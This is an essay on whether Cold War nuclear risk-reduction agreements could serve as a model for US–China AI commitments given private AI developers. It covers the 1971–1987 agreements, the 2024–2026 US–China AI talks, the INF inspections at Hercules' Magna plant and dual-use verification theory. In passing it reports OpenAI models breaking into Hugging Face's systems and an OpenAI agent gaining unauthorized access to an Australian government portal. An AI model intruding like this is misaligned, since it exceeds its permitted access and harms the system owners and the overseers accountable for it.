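# Private AI developers and US–China risk-reduction agreements: what changes when governments do not own the technology

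## What Cold War agreements bound, and what an AI agreement would have to bind

A risk-reduction commitment is a promise between governments meant to prevent accidents, misreading or misuse of a dangerous technology. Unlike an arms limit, such as a ceiling on missile launchers, it does not restrict how much of the technology either side may have. The United States and the Soviet Union made several risk-reduction commitments about their nuclear weapons and naval forces. The United States and China have held official talks on artificial intelligence since 2024, and some of what they have discussed resembles those earlier promises. Much of the concern is with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

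The Soviet and American governments owned the warheads and ships they made promises about. Commercial companies build frontier AI, sell it to civilians and sometimes publish it for anyone to download. There is disagreement about how far that difference limits what Washington and Beijing can promise each other, and the answer depends a good deal on the promise.

### Four agreements between owners

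In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which dealt mainly with accidents. Each side agreed to guard against accidental or unauthorized use of the "nuclear weapons under its control", to notify the other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and to give advance notice of missile launches that would pass beyond its territory toward the other. If a weapon went astray, "the Party whose nuclear weapon is involved" was responsible for rendering it harmless or destroying it. The drafters assumed that a government owned every weapon.

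The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 was meant to prevent collisions and dangerous maneuvers between the US and Soviet navies. The governments promised to instruct "the commanding officers of their respective ships". They defined ships as warships or naval auxiliaries and aircraft as military aircraft, so the agreement placed no obligations on merchant captains. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed it, and both could give the necessary orders themselves. A 1973 protocol added civilian ships, but only to protect them from mock attacks by naval crews.

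The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1973, was broader and vaguer. The two governments promised to conduct their relations so as to avoid a nuclear confrontation, and to consult urgently if a risk of nuclear war appeared. The agreement governed the conduct of national leaders and their diplomats. In 1987 the two sides agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, each to operate "on behalf of and under the control of its respective Government". The American center was in the State Department and the Soviet center was in the Ministry of Defense. The centers used a dedicated link to exchange information, including the notices of missile launches that the agreements of 1971 and 1972 already required.

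In all four cases, the government that made the promise also commanded the people who had to keep it. Private contractors built much of the American arsenal, but none could launch a missile or order a destroyer to change course.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing about AI

The American and Chinese governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the US side, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The two governments published separate accounts and no joint statement.

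In November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its own account of the meeting, but they signed nothing. This was a political commitment, which is not legally binding. Asia Society, writing before the events of autumn 2026, called it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

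Talks resumed at the presidential level when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said a few days later that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, but he described no agenda. In the Stanford University DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the new consultation channels would achieve.

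Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the dialogue in New York in September 2026, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry described it as the first dialogue on AI, but the two countries had held earlier talks in Geneva. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), published in July, more accurately described it as the first under the Trump administration. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the American side proposed a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. In public, however, Trump told the UN General Assembly two days before the summit that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he posted that he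 wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail.

The summit produced the most definite text so far. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items, with a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses nearly the same words, but it calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and places the next exchange "by" November. Both governments put the incident channel in writing, but neither defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear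 what kinds of event would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the Chinese statement as a single page, light on details. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which more closely resembles the agreements of the 1970s.

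Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the remarks quoted in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, he first describes the agreement as covering "any military decisions", then "major military actions", then the launch of a "major military operation". A drone strike on a single vehicle would fall under the first description but quite possibly not the other two.

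The Chinese accounts do not present even the narrowest version of the understanding as a joint commitment. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure human control of AI, but does not mention military use. The longer Chinese-language report by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), adds that Trump named super intelligence, along with agriculture and energy, as a field for more cooperation. It records an agreement on an action plan for the overall relationship, but no agreement on AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge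 of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

On this evidence, the Lima sentence deserves more weight than the Shenzhen understanding, because both governments recorded it in matching terms, while the only evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is one official's recollection on television. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more, however. The two countries have not yet agreed to anything like the 1971 agreement, which lists events that trigger a duty to notify.

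### Who builds frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the leading American models. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, ByteDance and younger companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. All are commercial firms, though the Chinese government can pressure its developers much more directly than the US government can.

AI developers provide their models to users in two ways. A company can keep the model on computers it controls and sell access through a chat application or an interface that other businesses build into their products. The company then sees at least some of what customers do, and it can refuse requests or close accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models this way. A company can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter this open-weight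 model, and the developer cannot recall it. Chinese firms have made open-weight release a large part of their business, and Beijing uses it to court other countries.

An incident in summer 2026 shows how much can happen outside government control. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his staff had tried to use closed American models in their defense, but the models' safeguards had blocked them. They instead used an open model from a Chinese company, which helped contain the damage. Roytburg reports his speech and those of the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who addressed the Council in September and asked governments for shared rules, including rapid reporting of incidents.

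### Kissinger and Allison's comparison

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and political scientist Graham Allison, is the best-known account of how AI differs from nuclear technology. The first of its three differences is that governments led the development of nuclear technology, while entrepreneurs and companies drive AI and are far ahead of anything comparable inside government. These companies also compete hard with one another, and Kissinger and Allison expected them to give national interests too little weight when trading off risks and rewards.

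The second difference Kissinger and Allison saw between nuclear weapons and AI is that AI is digital. Nuclear weapons required a complex industrial base and were physical objects that an adversary could count. Constraints emerged where each superpower could verify what the other was doing. AI work goes on in laboratories and in people's heads, and outsiders can hardly observe its deployment. The third difference is speed. Arms control took decades to develop, but Kissinger and Allison thought AI was spreading too fast for long negotiations. They believed restraints would have to come before each society built AI into its security structure.

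The difficulty of counting matters most for an arms limit, because each side needs to know how many weapons the other has. It matters less for a promise to telephone the other side after an accident, like the one in the 1971 agreement, which did not depend on counting warheads. Speed is a reason to prefer simple promises to elaborate ones. Of these three points, only private development raises the question of whether a government is the right party to make the promise.

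Kissinger and Allison wanted Biden and Xi to meet and tell each other what each country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses of AI, and how it was ensuring that its companies were "not exporting risks". They also proposed an advisory group of scientists from both countries, modeled on Track II talks, which are unofficial meetings of experts, former officials and company staff. Within the United States, they called for a national commission to recommend mandatory safeguards, including stress tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model. These proposals assume that a government can answer for its companies if it first regulates them.

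### The argument from private ownership

A more pessimistic conclusion is available from the same facts. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The Cold War risk-reduction agreements bound the governments that owned and commanded the weapons.
2. Companies, not governments, own and run frontier AI.
3. A state can promise only what it controls.
4. The spread of AI through civilian life weakens whatever control the state has.
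5. Therefore the old forms of agreement do not carry over to AI.

The wording of the four agreements supports the first premise fairly well, and the second is true of the models themselves, if not of every use a government makes of them. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is ambiguous. If "controls" means "owns and commands", the premise is false as a description of how states behave. At the September summit where they agreed on the incident channel, the two governments also dealt with fentanyl. ABC News reports that the White House welcomed China's move to put export controls on two more of the chemicals used to make the drug. Commercial firms make and ship these chemicals, but Beijing can still make commitments about them because it can license exports and punish firms that ship without a license.

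If "controls" instead means "can reliably direct by law", the premise is much more plausible, but private ownership alone no longer implies that a state cannot promise. That also depends on what powers each government has over its developers and whether it would use them. The fourth premise then matters more, since licensing a few factories is a different task from licensing software with a very large number of users.

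### Three promises

Three possible promises test the argument, because they differ in who holds the system or the facts that the promise concerns.

The nuclear-control promise, in substance the Lima understanding, is that humans, not AI, decide on the use of nuclear weapons. It concerns nuclear command and control, which the state holds in both countries. A company might supply a model that helps to sort sensor data or draft options for commanders, and a badly designed one could in practice displace human judgment. But the government chooses what to buy, where to install it and who must authorize a launch. Apart from the reference to AI, the promise could have appeared in the 1971 agreement, and the second premise of the argument barely applies to it.

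Under the incident-notice promise, each government tells the other promptly of a serious AI incident that could affect it, but nothing in the promise ensures that either government learns the facts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the records of what the agent did, and of what it had been set to do, would have been on OpenAI's computers, and the ministry might have noticed the intrusion before anyone in Washington heard of it. A Soviet or American officer who lost track of a warhead had a chain of command to report to, whereas an engineer at an AI company has an employer and reports to the government only if a law or contract requires it or the company decides to.

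The access promise, which goes furthest, commits each government to keeping models above an agreed danger level away from non-state attackers, such as criminal groups and terrorists. The two governments have some common ground here. Xi spoke in September of guarding together against "the misuse or malicious use of AI", and Bessent complained after Shenzhen that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. The promise also has a nuclear precedent. Kissinger and Allison recall that Washington and Moscow each feared rogue actors in the other's territory, so they told each other about the practices and technologies they used to keep weapons secure. They could do so because they owned and guarded the arsenals themselves.

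AI developers control the equivalent safeguards. They hold the weights of closed models, decide who may open an account, and are usually the first to learn, from their own tests, how dangerous a new model is. A government that made the access promise would be promising that these firms will screen their customers and protect their computers against theft. For an open-weight model, the government would have to act before publication, because afterwards neither it nor the developer could secure the copies on machines in many countries.

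## How private companies figured in the nuclear arsenals

Cold War agreements bound the owners of the weapons. In the Soviet Union, the whole nuclear enterprise belonged to the state. In the United States, the armed services owned the missiles, but chemical companies, aircraft makers and a university ran many of the places where Americans designed and built nuclear arms.

The phrase "state-controlled" covers four things: who owns the product, who operates the plant, who knows how to make the product, and who else can buy it. A government can control some of these more tightly than others.

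### Government plants, company managers

The Army ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build an atomic bomb, but lacked the industrial skills it needed, so it hired companies. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. DuPont supplied the managers and engineers, but the government owned the reactors and the plutonium.

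This arrangement, known as government-owned, contractor-operated, outlasted the war. General Electric took over Hanford in 1946, Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and Dow Chemical made plutonium cores for bombs at Rocky Flats, near Denver. The University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and made it the owner of all fissionable material in the country, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The Commission also owned the plants that produced this material, apart from small research installations. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for producing fissionable material or making weapons. The Act treated information on these subjects as "restricted data" from the moment it was created, even if a company's engineer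 had worked it out. But the Act also let the Commission hire contractors to run its plants, which left much of the operation to private firms.

The government did not always know what went on inside the plants it owned. In 1989 federal investigators needed a search warrant to find out what Rockwell International, the contractor then running the government's Rocky Flats plant, had been doing there. Agents raided the plant that year, and in 1992 the company pleaded guilty to environmental crimes at the site.

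The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened part of the nuclear field to private owners. Companies could build and run power reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission and apply for access to some restricted data. The government owned the fuel until 1964, when Congress permitted private ownership. The Act made it a crime for a private party to make or possess a nuclear weapon. After the Act, the United States had a commercial nuclear industry alongside its noncommercial military complex.

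International inspectors later entered civilian nuclear plants in many countries. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that governments declare the nuclear material on their territory, including material for power stations, and inspectors check these declarations with measurements and surveillance on site. Baker lists two difficulties that AI treaties would plausibly share with nuclear ones: restricting companies as well as governments, and protecting sensitive information. The inspections have a mixed record. Inspectors who concentrated on declared plants repeatedly missed secret ones, and governments greatly strengthened the system only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb.

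Companies played a larger role in missiles than in warheads because they often owned the missile factories as well as running them. The government supervised them as a customer. According to the Deseret News article *Dangerous conditions at rocket firms*, Air Force inspectors examined three private rocket-motor makers, including Hercules Inc. in Magna, Utah, and found some of the same hazards that had caused a fatal explosion at another company's plant in 1987.

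This kind of supervision also had limits. The Deseret News article *Tape recordings may back up claims of Hercules wrongdoing* describes recordings from 1994 and 1995 that became evidence in a former inspector's fraud suit against Hercules. Employees complained of pressure to skip repairs and quality checks, and one quality inspector said staff were often invited to take a break for a couple of hours. If the recordings are representative, even the Pentagon depended on a contractor's staff to learn whether the contractor was following procedure.

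### Soviet ministries

Soviet industry had no private contractors of this kind. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building ran nuclear warhead production, and the Ministry of Defense Industry was responsible for the missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals. Factory managers had interests of their own, but the state was the factories' only owner.

When the two countries prepared for inspections in 1988, a Soviet factory director could negotiate for his government, whereas Washington had to reach its own arrangements with Hercules separately. Three Soviet officials came to Utah in February to plan the inspections, including Vladimir Sadovnikov, the general director of the Votkinsk works. They met Americans from the Defense Department's new inspection agency and the State Department, according to *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the agency's official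 history that the Federation of American Scientists hosts online. Another chapter, *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, records that one man represented both the ministry and the plant in Votkinsk that summer.

### Soviet inspectors in Utah

Those preparations were for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. As an arms-reduction treaty, it asked more of both countries than a risk-reduction commitment does. They promised to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers and produce no more. To check the ban on production, each side could post inspectors at the gates of one missile plant in the other's territory.

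The United States wanted this right because of the plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, and American officials worried that an SS-20 could leave the plant inside an SS-25 canister. The Soviet Union received a matching right at Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile from 1982 until June 1987. The chapters of the official history differ on who chose the Magna plant. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* says the United States chose it because it needed a site for reciprocity, while the chapter on preparations says the Soviet Union did. The treaty called for an "agreed" facility, so both accounts may be partly right.

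American officials did not want Soviet inspectors to move freely through American factories. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* reported in 1987 that the prospect was dividing US intelligence. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the agency's deputy director conceded that only inspections "anytime, anywhere" offered any hope of ruling out a hidden missile. But he did not think it was in the American interest to give the Soviet Union the same right in the United States. For the plants at Magna and Votkinsk, negotiators agreed that inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter but could not go inside.

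Hercules did not welcome the arrangement at first. The official history of the On-Site Inspection Agency cites a Washington Post article from June 1, 1988, the day the treaty took effect, headlined "Missile Maker Unhappy That Russians Are Coming". The surrounding complex, the Bacchus Works, also made motors for the MX, Trident and Midgetman missiles, which the treaty did not cover. This probably explains some of the company's unease. In late June the agency's director, General Roland Lajoie, thanked Hercules for its "cooperation" after what the history calls a difficult start.

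In between, a naval officer, Lieutenant Commander James Szatkowski, led a small detachment of technical managers, contract specialists and security staff at Magna. The detachment worked with Hercules to start building a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around the 185 acres where the company had made Pershing motors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history. The government built a single road out of the plant for any vehicle large enough to carry the missile's longest stage. All employees and senior managers received training on the treaty and security. The plant was still making other rocket motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week.

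Colonel Anatoly Samarin and 21 other Soviet inspectors arrived on July 2, 1988. The treaty allowed up to 30. They waited until July 5 to begin, out of respect for Independence Day, and then watched every vehicle that left the fenced area, around the clock. They could stop, measure and weigh any vehicle that exceeded certain dimensions, and American officials had to declare such vehicles and send them out by the special road. The inspectors used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether the cargo was more than 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter, the size of a Pershing II first stage. The two governments cut the length to 3.25 meters in December 1989, according to a note in the Federation of American Scientists' copy. American escorts stayed with the inspectors and confirmed their measurements.

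According to Lajoie's *The INF Treaty*, Magna had about as many American escorts as Soviet inspectors. The Soviet Union could also have installed an imaging system there but chose not to. The US government proposed housing the inspectors in a $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool and tennis court in a nearby town. The Soviet side accepted and, as the inspecting country, had to pay for it under the treaty.

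Weekly meetings between the team chiefs settled minor problems at Magna. The one serious dispute arose at Votkinsk in March 1990, over an X-ray machine that the Americans had installed to look inside missile railcars. The Soviet side had not accepted that the machine was ready for use. Plant officials moved three railcars out without letting the inspectors scan them, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Delegations from both capitals then met at the plant for five days and agreed on changes, and the machine was working by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the official history. State ownership of the plant evidently did not make inspections there any easier. The history is the inspection agency's account of its own work, so it may make Magna sound smoother than it was, but it describes the Votkinsk dispute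 at length and treats it as the only major exception to a routine that worked at both sites.

After the Soviet Union dissolved, Russian inspectors kept the right to monitor the plant until May 31, 2001, when the treaty's inspection provisions expired, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Hercules had sold its missile business to Alliant Techsystems in 1995, but the right applied to the site, and the United States had to honor it whichever company was in charge.

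### Companies as hosts and inspectors

Magna was the only American plant with resident Soviet inspectors, but other contractors, including General Dynamics, had to admit visiting teams. General Dynamics' Convair division had made launchers for ground-launched cruise missiles at Air Force Plant 19 in San Diego. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment* quotes George Roos, a Convair vice president, as saying the company first thought that inspections "could be real bad news if improperly handled". Roos took Russian lessons and sent employees to a course on Soviet affairs.

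The Pentagon telephoned Convair at 3:30 a.m. on July 3, 1988, to give four hours' notice of the company's first inspection. Convair had to provide food, beds, guides and security, which the Defense Department reimbursed. Production continued during two later visits. If inspectors asked to see inside a box and company officials refused, an American photographed the box with a Soviet-owned camera, and the pictures went into the report. A company employee's refusal could therefore become part of the treaty record. Most of this comes from Roos, who had reason to present the visits as a success, but a company that had obstructed the inspectors would probably not have invited a reporter to hear about the visits.

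The United States also hired a private company to carry out its own inspections. Hughes Technical Services won a $1.8 million contract to run the monitoring equipment at Votkinsk, and it supplied up to 23 of the 30 Americans there. Military officers from the inspection agency commanded the site and dealt with Soviet officials, and the government kept the authority to interpret the treaty.

These cases show that Washington could promise foreign inspection of private factories and then deliver it. They show less about how it would deal with a company that had other customers. A House subcommittee heard at a 1985 hearing, recorded in the U.S. Congress' *Federal Securities Laws and Defense*, that 94 cents of every dollar of General Dynamics' revenue came from the Defense Department. A firm in that position has little reason to fight the Pentagon over a few inspections a year. The ban on production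 was even easier to carry out at Magna, because Hercules had no other buyer for Pershing motors once the Army stopped ordering them.

### Civilian ships and naval duties

The 1973 protocol to the Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with private parties differently, by barring mock attacks on civilian ships. It grew out of the first meeting of the agreement's review committee, where American and Soviet officials recognized that the agreement would work better with some understanding about nonmilitary ships, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary. The two governments signed the protocol in Washington on May 22, and it took effect the same day.

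Under the protocol, naval pilots who were already barred from practicing bombing runs on foreign destroyers could no longer practice them on foreign freighters either. Pedrozo (2012) credits the 1972 agreement with all but eliminating unsafe ship handling and flying between the two navies for forty years. This is good evidence that governments can restrain their own forces by agreement, but it doesn't show that the same method restrains civilians, because nobody tried it on them.

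The United States and China both signed the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in 2014, which sets rules on safe distances, speeds and communication. The code does not cover coast guard or other civilian vessels, which China has increasingly used to back its territorial claims, MarineLink reports. An AI commitment that bound only the armed forces would leave a similar gap. It would not have applied to the OpenAI agent that got into the Australian government portal, because the agent belonged to a company. The naval agreements offer no model for covering private conduct, but some other treaties do cover it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, makes states responsible for what their companies do in space.

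### Hercules and an AI developer

Hercules was a private company, like the leading AI developers, but they have little else in common on the four matters that the term "state-controlled" combines.

| | Hercules and the Pershing II motor | A frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the product? | The US Army owned the missiles, which inspectors could count and measure | The company owns the model, which is a file that anyone with access can copy |
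| Who operates the plant? | The company, under close government supervision | The company, often on computers it rents from other firms |
| Who holds the knowledge? | The company and the Pentagon, under rules on classified information | Mostly company staff, though researchers publish some of it |
| Who else can buy? | Nobody; the motor had no civilian use | Businesses, consumers and governments in many countries |

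The last row needs a qualification, because Hercules' plants at Magna also made booster motors for the Titan IV and Delta II space rockets, according to the Deseret News' *Utah built rocket engine blows up*. But those boosters were separate products from the Pershing motors, and inspectors could tell a prohibited stage by its size. Fencing the site and measuring what left it worked because every banned object had to leave by road. An AI company, by contrast, may sell the same model to a bank, a student and an army.

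Baker is more hopeful about finding something to count in AI. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialized chips, and inspectors could check chips in a data center much as they check nuclear material, if engineers first develop ways to keep the owners' data private. Chips would again give inspectors a physical object to verify, but only for training. Checking them would do little about a finished model that has already been copied outside the data center.

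The first premise of the argument from private ownership is correct in that the governments that made the promises owned the finished weapons. But in the United States the state did not run the whole nuclear enterprise. Private firms operated much of it, and the US government still made commitments that depended on those firms and kept those commitments for years. Private operation is therefore a weak reason to think that a government cannot make promises about AI.

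Knowledge and the market are stronger reasons, but they affect some of the three sample promises more than others. The nuclear-control promise concerns a system that the military buys and runs, so Hercules is a fair comparison. However, an AI company with plenty of other customers can refuse the Pentagon's terms, as Anthropic did in 2026. The incident-notice promise depends on information that the company gets first. The government faced that problem at Rocky Flats even though it owned the whole site, and it would start with less access at an AI company.

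The weapons plants are a poor precedent for the access promise because they had no buyers other than the government to screen. The private reactor operators that Congress allowed into the field in 1954 are a closer precedent. They have civilian customers and need a license to operate. Under an agreement in force since 1980, the United States also lets international inspectors into civilian nuclear plants that the inspectors choose from an American list, and federal rules require the private operators to admit them. But reactor fuel is heavy, radioactive and scarce, and utilities sell their customers electricity rather than uranium, while a company that publishes an open-weight model gives away the equivalent of the fuel.

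## Why civilian use makes a technology harder to limit

AI is both privately owned and widely used, but a technology can be one without the other. The Soviet state owned practically every truck in the country, yet trucks were everywhere, hauling grain for farms and shells for the army. Conversely, a single private company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, but it has few buyers. Because of this and export controls, outsiders can trace the machines fairly well, as Hickey (2024) notes in *The GPT Dilemma*.

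The fourth premise of the argument from private ownership was that AI weakens whatever control a state has over it as it spreads through civilian life. That could be true even though private ownership by itself is a weak obstacle.

### Catching cheats and keeping secrets

The fullest account of how civilian use affects arms control is *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe. Almost every military technology is dual use, meaning that it also has civilian uses, yet governments have limited many of them. Vaynman and Volpe therefore look for differences among dual-use technologies and find two that matter for arms control.

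They call the first distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. A battleship has heavy guns and armor that a freighter lacks, whereas the same microbe may serve a vaccine laboratory and a weapons program. Distinguishability also depends on whether military and civilian versions are made on the same production line, whether their owners deploy them in similar ways, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. When it is low, a government needs more information to detect cheating, so it must spy better or send inspectors who can look more closely.

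The second property is integration, or how deeply a technology is built into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many uses, such as ships and explosives, are highly integrated. Nuclear technology is expensive and has a few important uses, so its integration is low. The more integrated a technology is, the more inspectors can learn beyond what they need to check compliance. An inspector at a uranium plant learns little about the country's other weapons, such as tanks. But an inspector who visits a drone factory to check a ban on armed drones may also see how the company builds power systems for its commercial models and how many military drones the factory could produce in a war.

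Governments can usually cope with one of these problems at a time. If a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart but the technology is isolated, they can admit inspectors without revealing much else. If it is widespread but its military uses are easy to recognize, they can rely on satellites and spies instead of inspectors. But if a technology has both problems, any inspection strict enough to catch cheating will expose too many other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and expect it to leave almost no room for agreement.

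### Rockets, satellites and warships

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in modern times. Some changed category as they developed, so they compared 29 episodes. By their own scoring, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

Long-range rockets became easier to limit over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centers, while missiles sat in underground silos. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments reached their first limits on intercontinental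 missiles. Other scholars give more credit to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply by citing a 1971 estimate in which US intelligence said that changes in the rockets themselves had made it possible to tell the two apart.

Satellites became harder to limit as their uses spread. Early ones did a few specialized jobs, and American analysts were confident that they could recognize a bomb in orbit. By the late 1970s, many spacecraft could maneuver close to a satellite to repair or wreck it, and both armed forces and businesses had come to depend on space. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the US Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans refused, but they struggled to find a way for Moscow to check that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections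 would risk disclosing too much about other American systems.

These talks ran into trouble over civilian uses even though no private owner was involved. The US government owned the Shuttle, and the Soviet government owned the space stations that worried US officials.

Governments handled verification differently in two other cases. Plants that make fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs, so the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 relied on inspections. West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but this fear was limited to nuclear secrets, and West Germany accepted the inspections. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because foreign intelligence services could recognize a battleship under construction.

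Five episodes fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has no formal inspection system. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) report in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the Soviet Union secretly violated the convention until defectors revealed the program, and that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because it might have exposed companies' proprietary information. The convention suggests that governments can reach agreements in the dead zone but have great difficulty checking compliance.

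That distinction matters for risk-reduction commitments because several from the Cold War also had no inspections. Vaynman and Volpe studied limits on having or using weapons, so their results apply less directly to a promise to share information after an accident.

Their evidence on the dead zone is also thinner than the total of 29 suggests. They count motor vehicles as strong support, but their table mentions no agreement on vehicles that governments even considered, as it does for drones and cyber weapons, so nobody may have wanted one. They also left out technologies, such as electricity, that merely improve other weapons, because they think states gain little from mutual restraint on them. Yet when they extend the theory to AI, they describe it as this kind of enabling technology. This makes their prediction about AI an extrapolation, although a reasonable one given how closely AI resembles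 cyber weapons.

### Placing AI in the scheme

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to face insurmountable problems. The software for military and civilian systems may look alike, and a government that opened its AI to inspectors could reveal much about its armed forces and companies. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their theory to general-purpose systems and also concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further, calling it structurally impossible to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI.

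This last claim is too strong. A government can forbid its officers to give any model the authority to launch missiles, even if no one can tell a military model from a civilian one. Considering the stages of AI separately is useful. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, does this for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products.

Satellites and sensors may be able to detect a large training run because it uses so much electricity and water and gives off so much heat. It is much harder to tell whether the finished model is for civilian or military use, because both uses rely on the same chips and often the same data. Hickey rates the distinguishability of computing power as low to medium, which is still higher than that of data or algorithms.

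A trained model's weights fit in a fairly small file that someone could move unnoticed. Fine-tuning, a second and much cheaper round of training on specialized data, can then turn a customer-service model into one that analyzes intelligence. Hickey expects the line between civilian and military models to blur further as models become more general.

Deployed software is somewhat easier to classify as civilian or military, but often only by finding out who is using it. When a model controls a weapon, observers can learn more from the hardware. A missile interceptor has a limited range whatever software guides it, and changing that range takes engineering work and tests that other countries can observe.

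| | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How integrated is it? | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | They can see a large site, but hardly its purpose | Few sites, though several customers may share one | Nuclear fuel plants |
| Model weights | Hardly at all | Very highly | Cyber weapons |
| Commercial deployment | Rarely, without records of who is using it | Very highly | Cyber weapons |
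| Military use | Fairly well for weapons, badly for planning and intelligence | Increasingly | Warships for the weapons, cyber weapons for the rest |

The comparison with nuclear fuel plants depends on privacy methods that Baker hopes engineers will develop. AI could also change categories, as rockets did. If armed forces came to use specialized models on specialized hardware, outsiders would recognize military AI more easily.

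### A few companies and very large data centers

The best reason to doubt that widespread civilian use puts AI beyond control is that few organizations can train a frontier model, though hundreds of millions of people may use one. A promise about training would therefore bind a small number of companies, most of them already known to both governments, and would cover buildings that are hard to hide.

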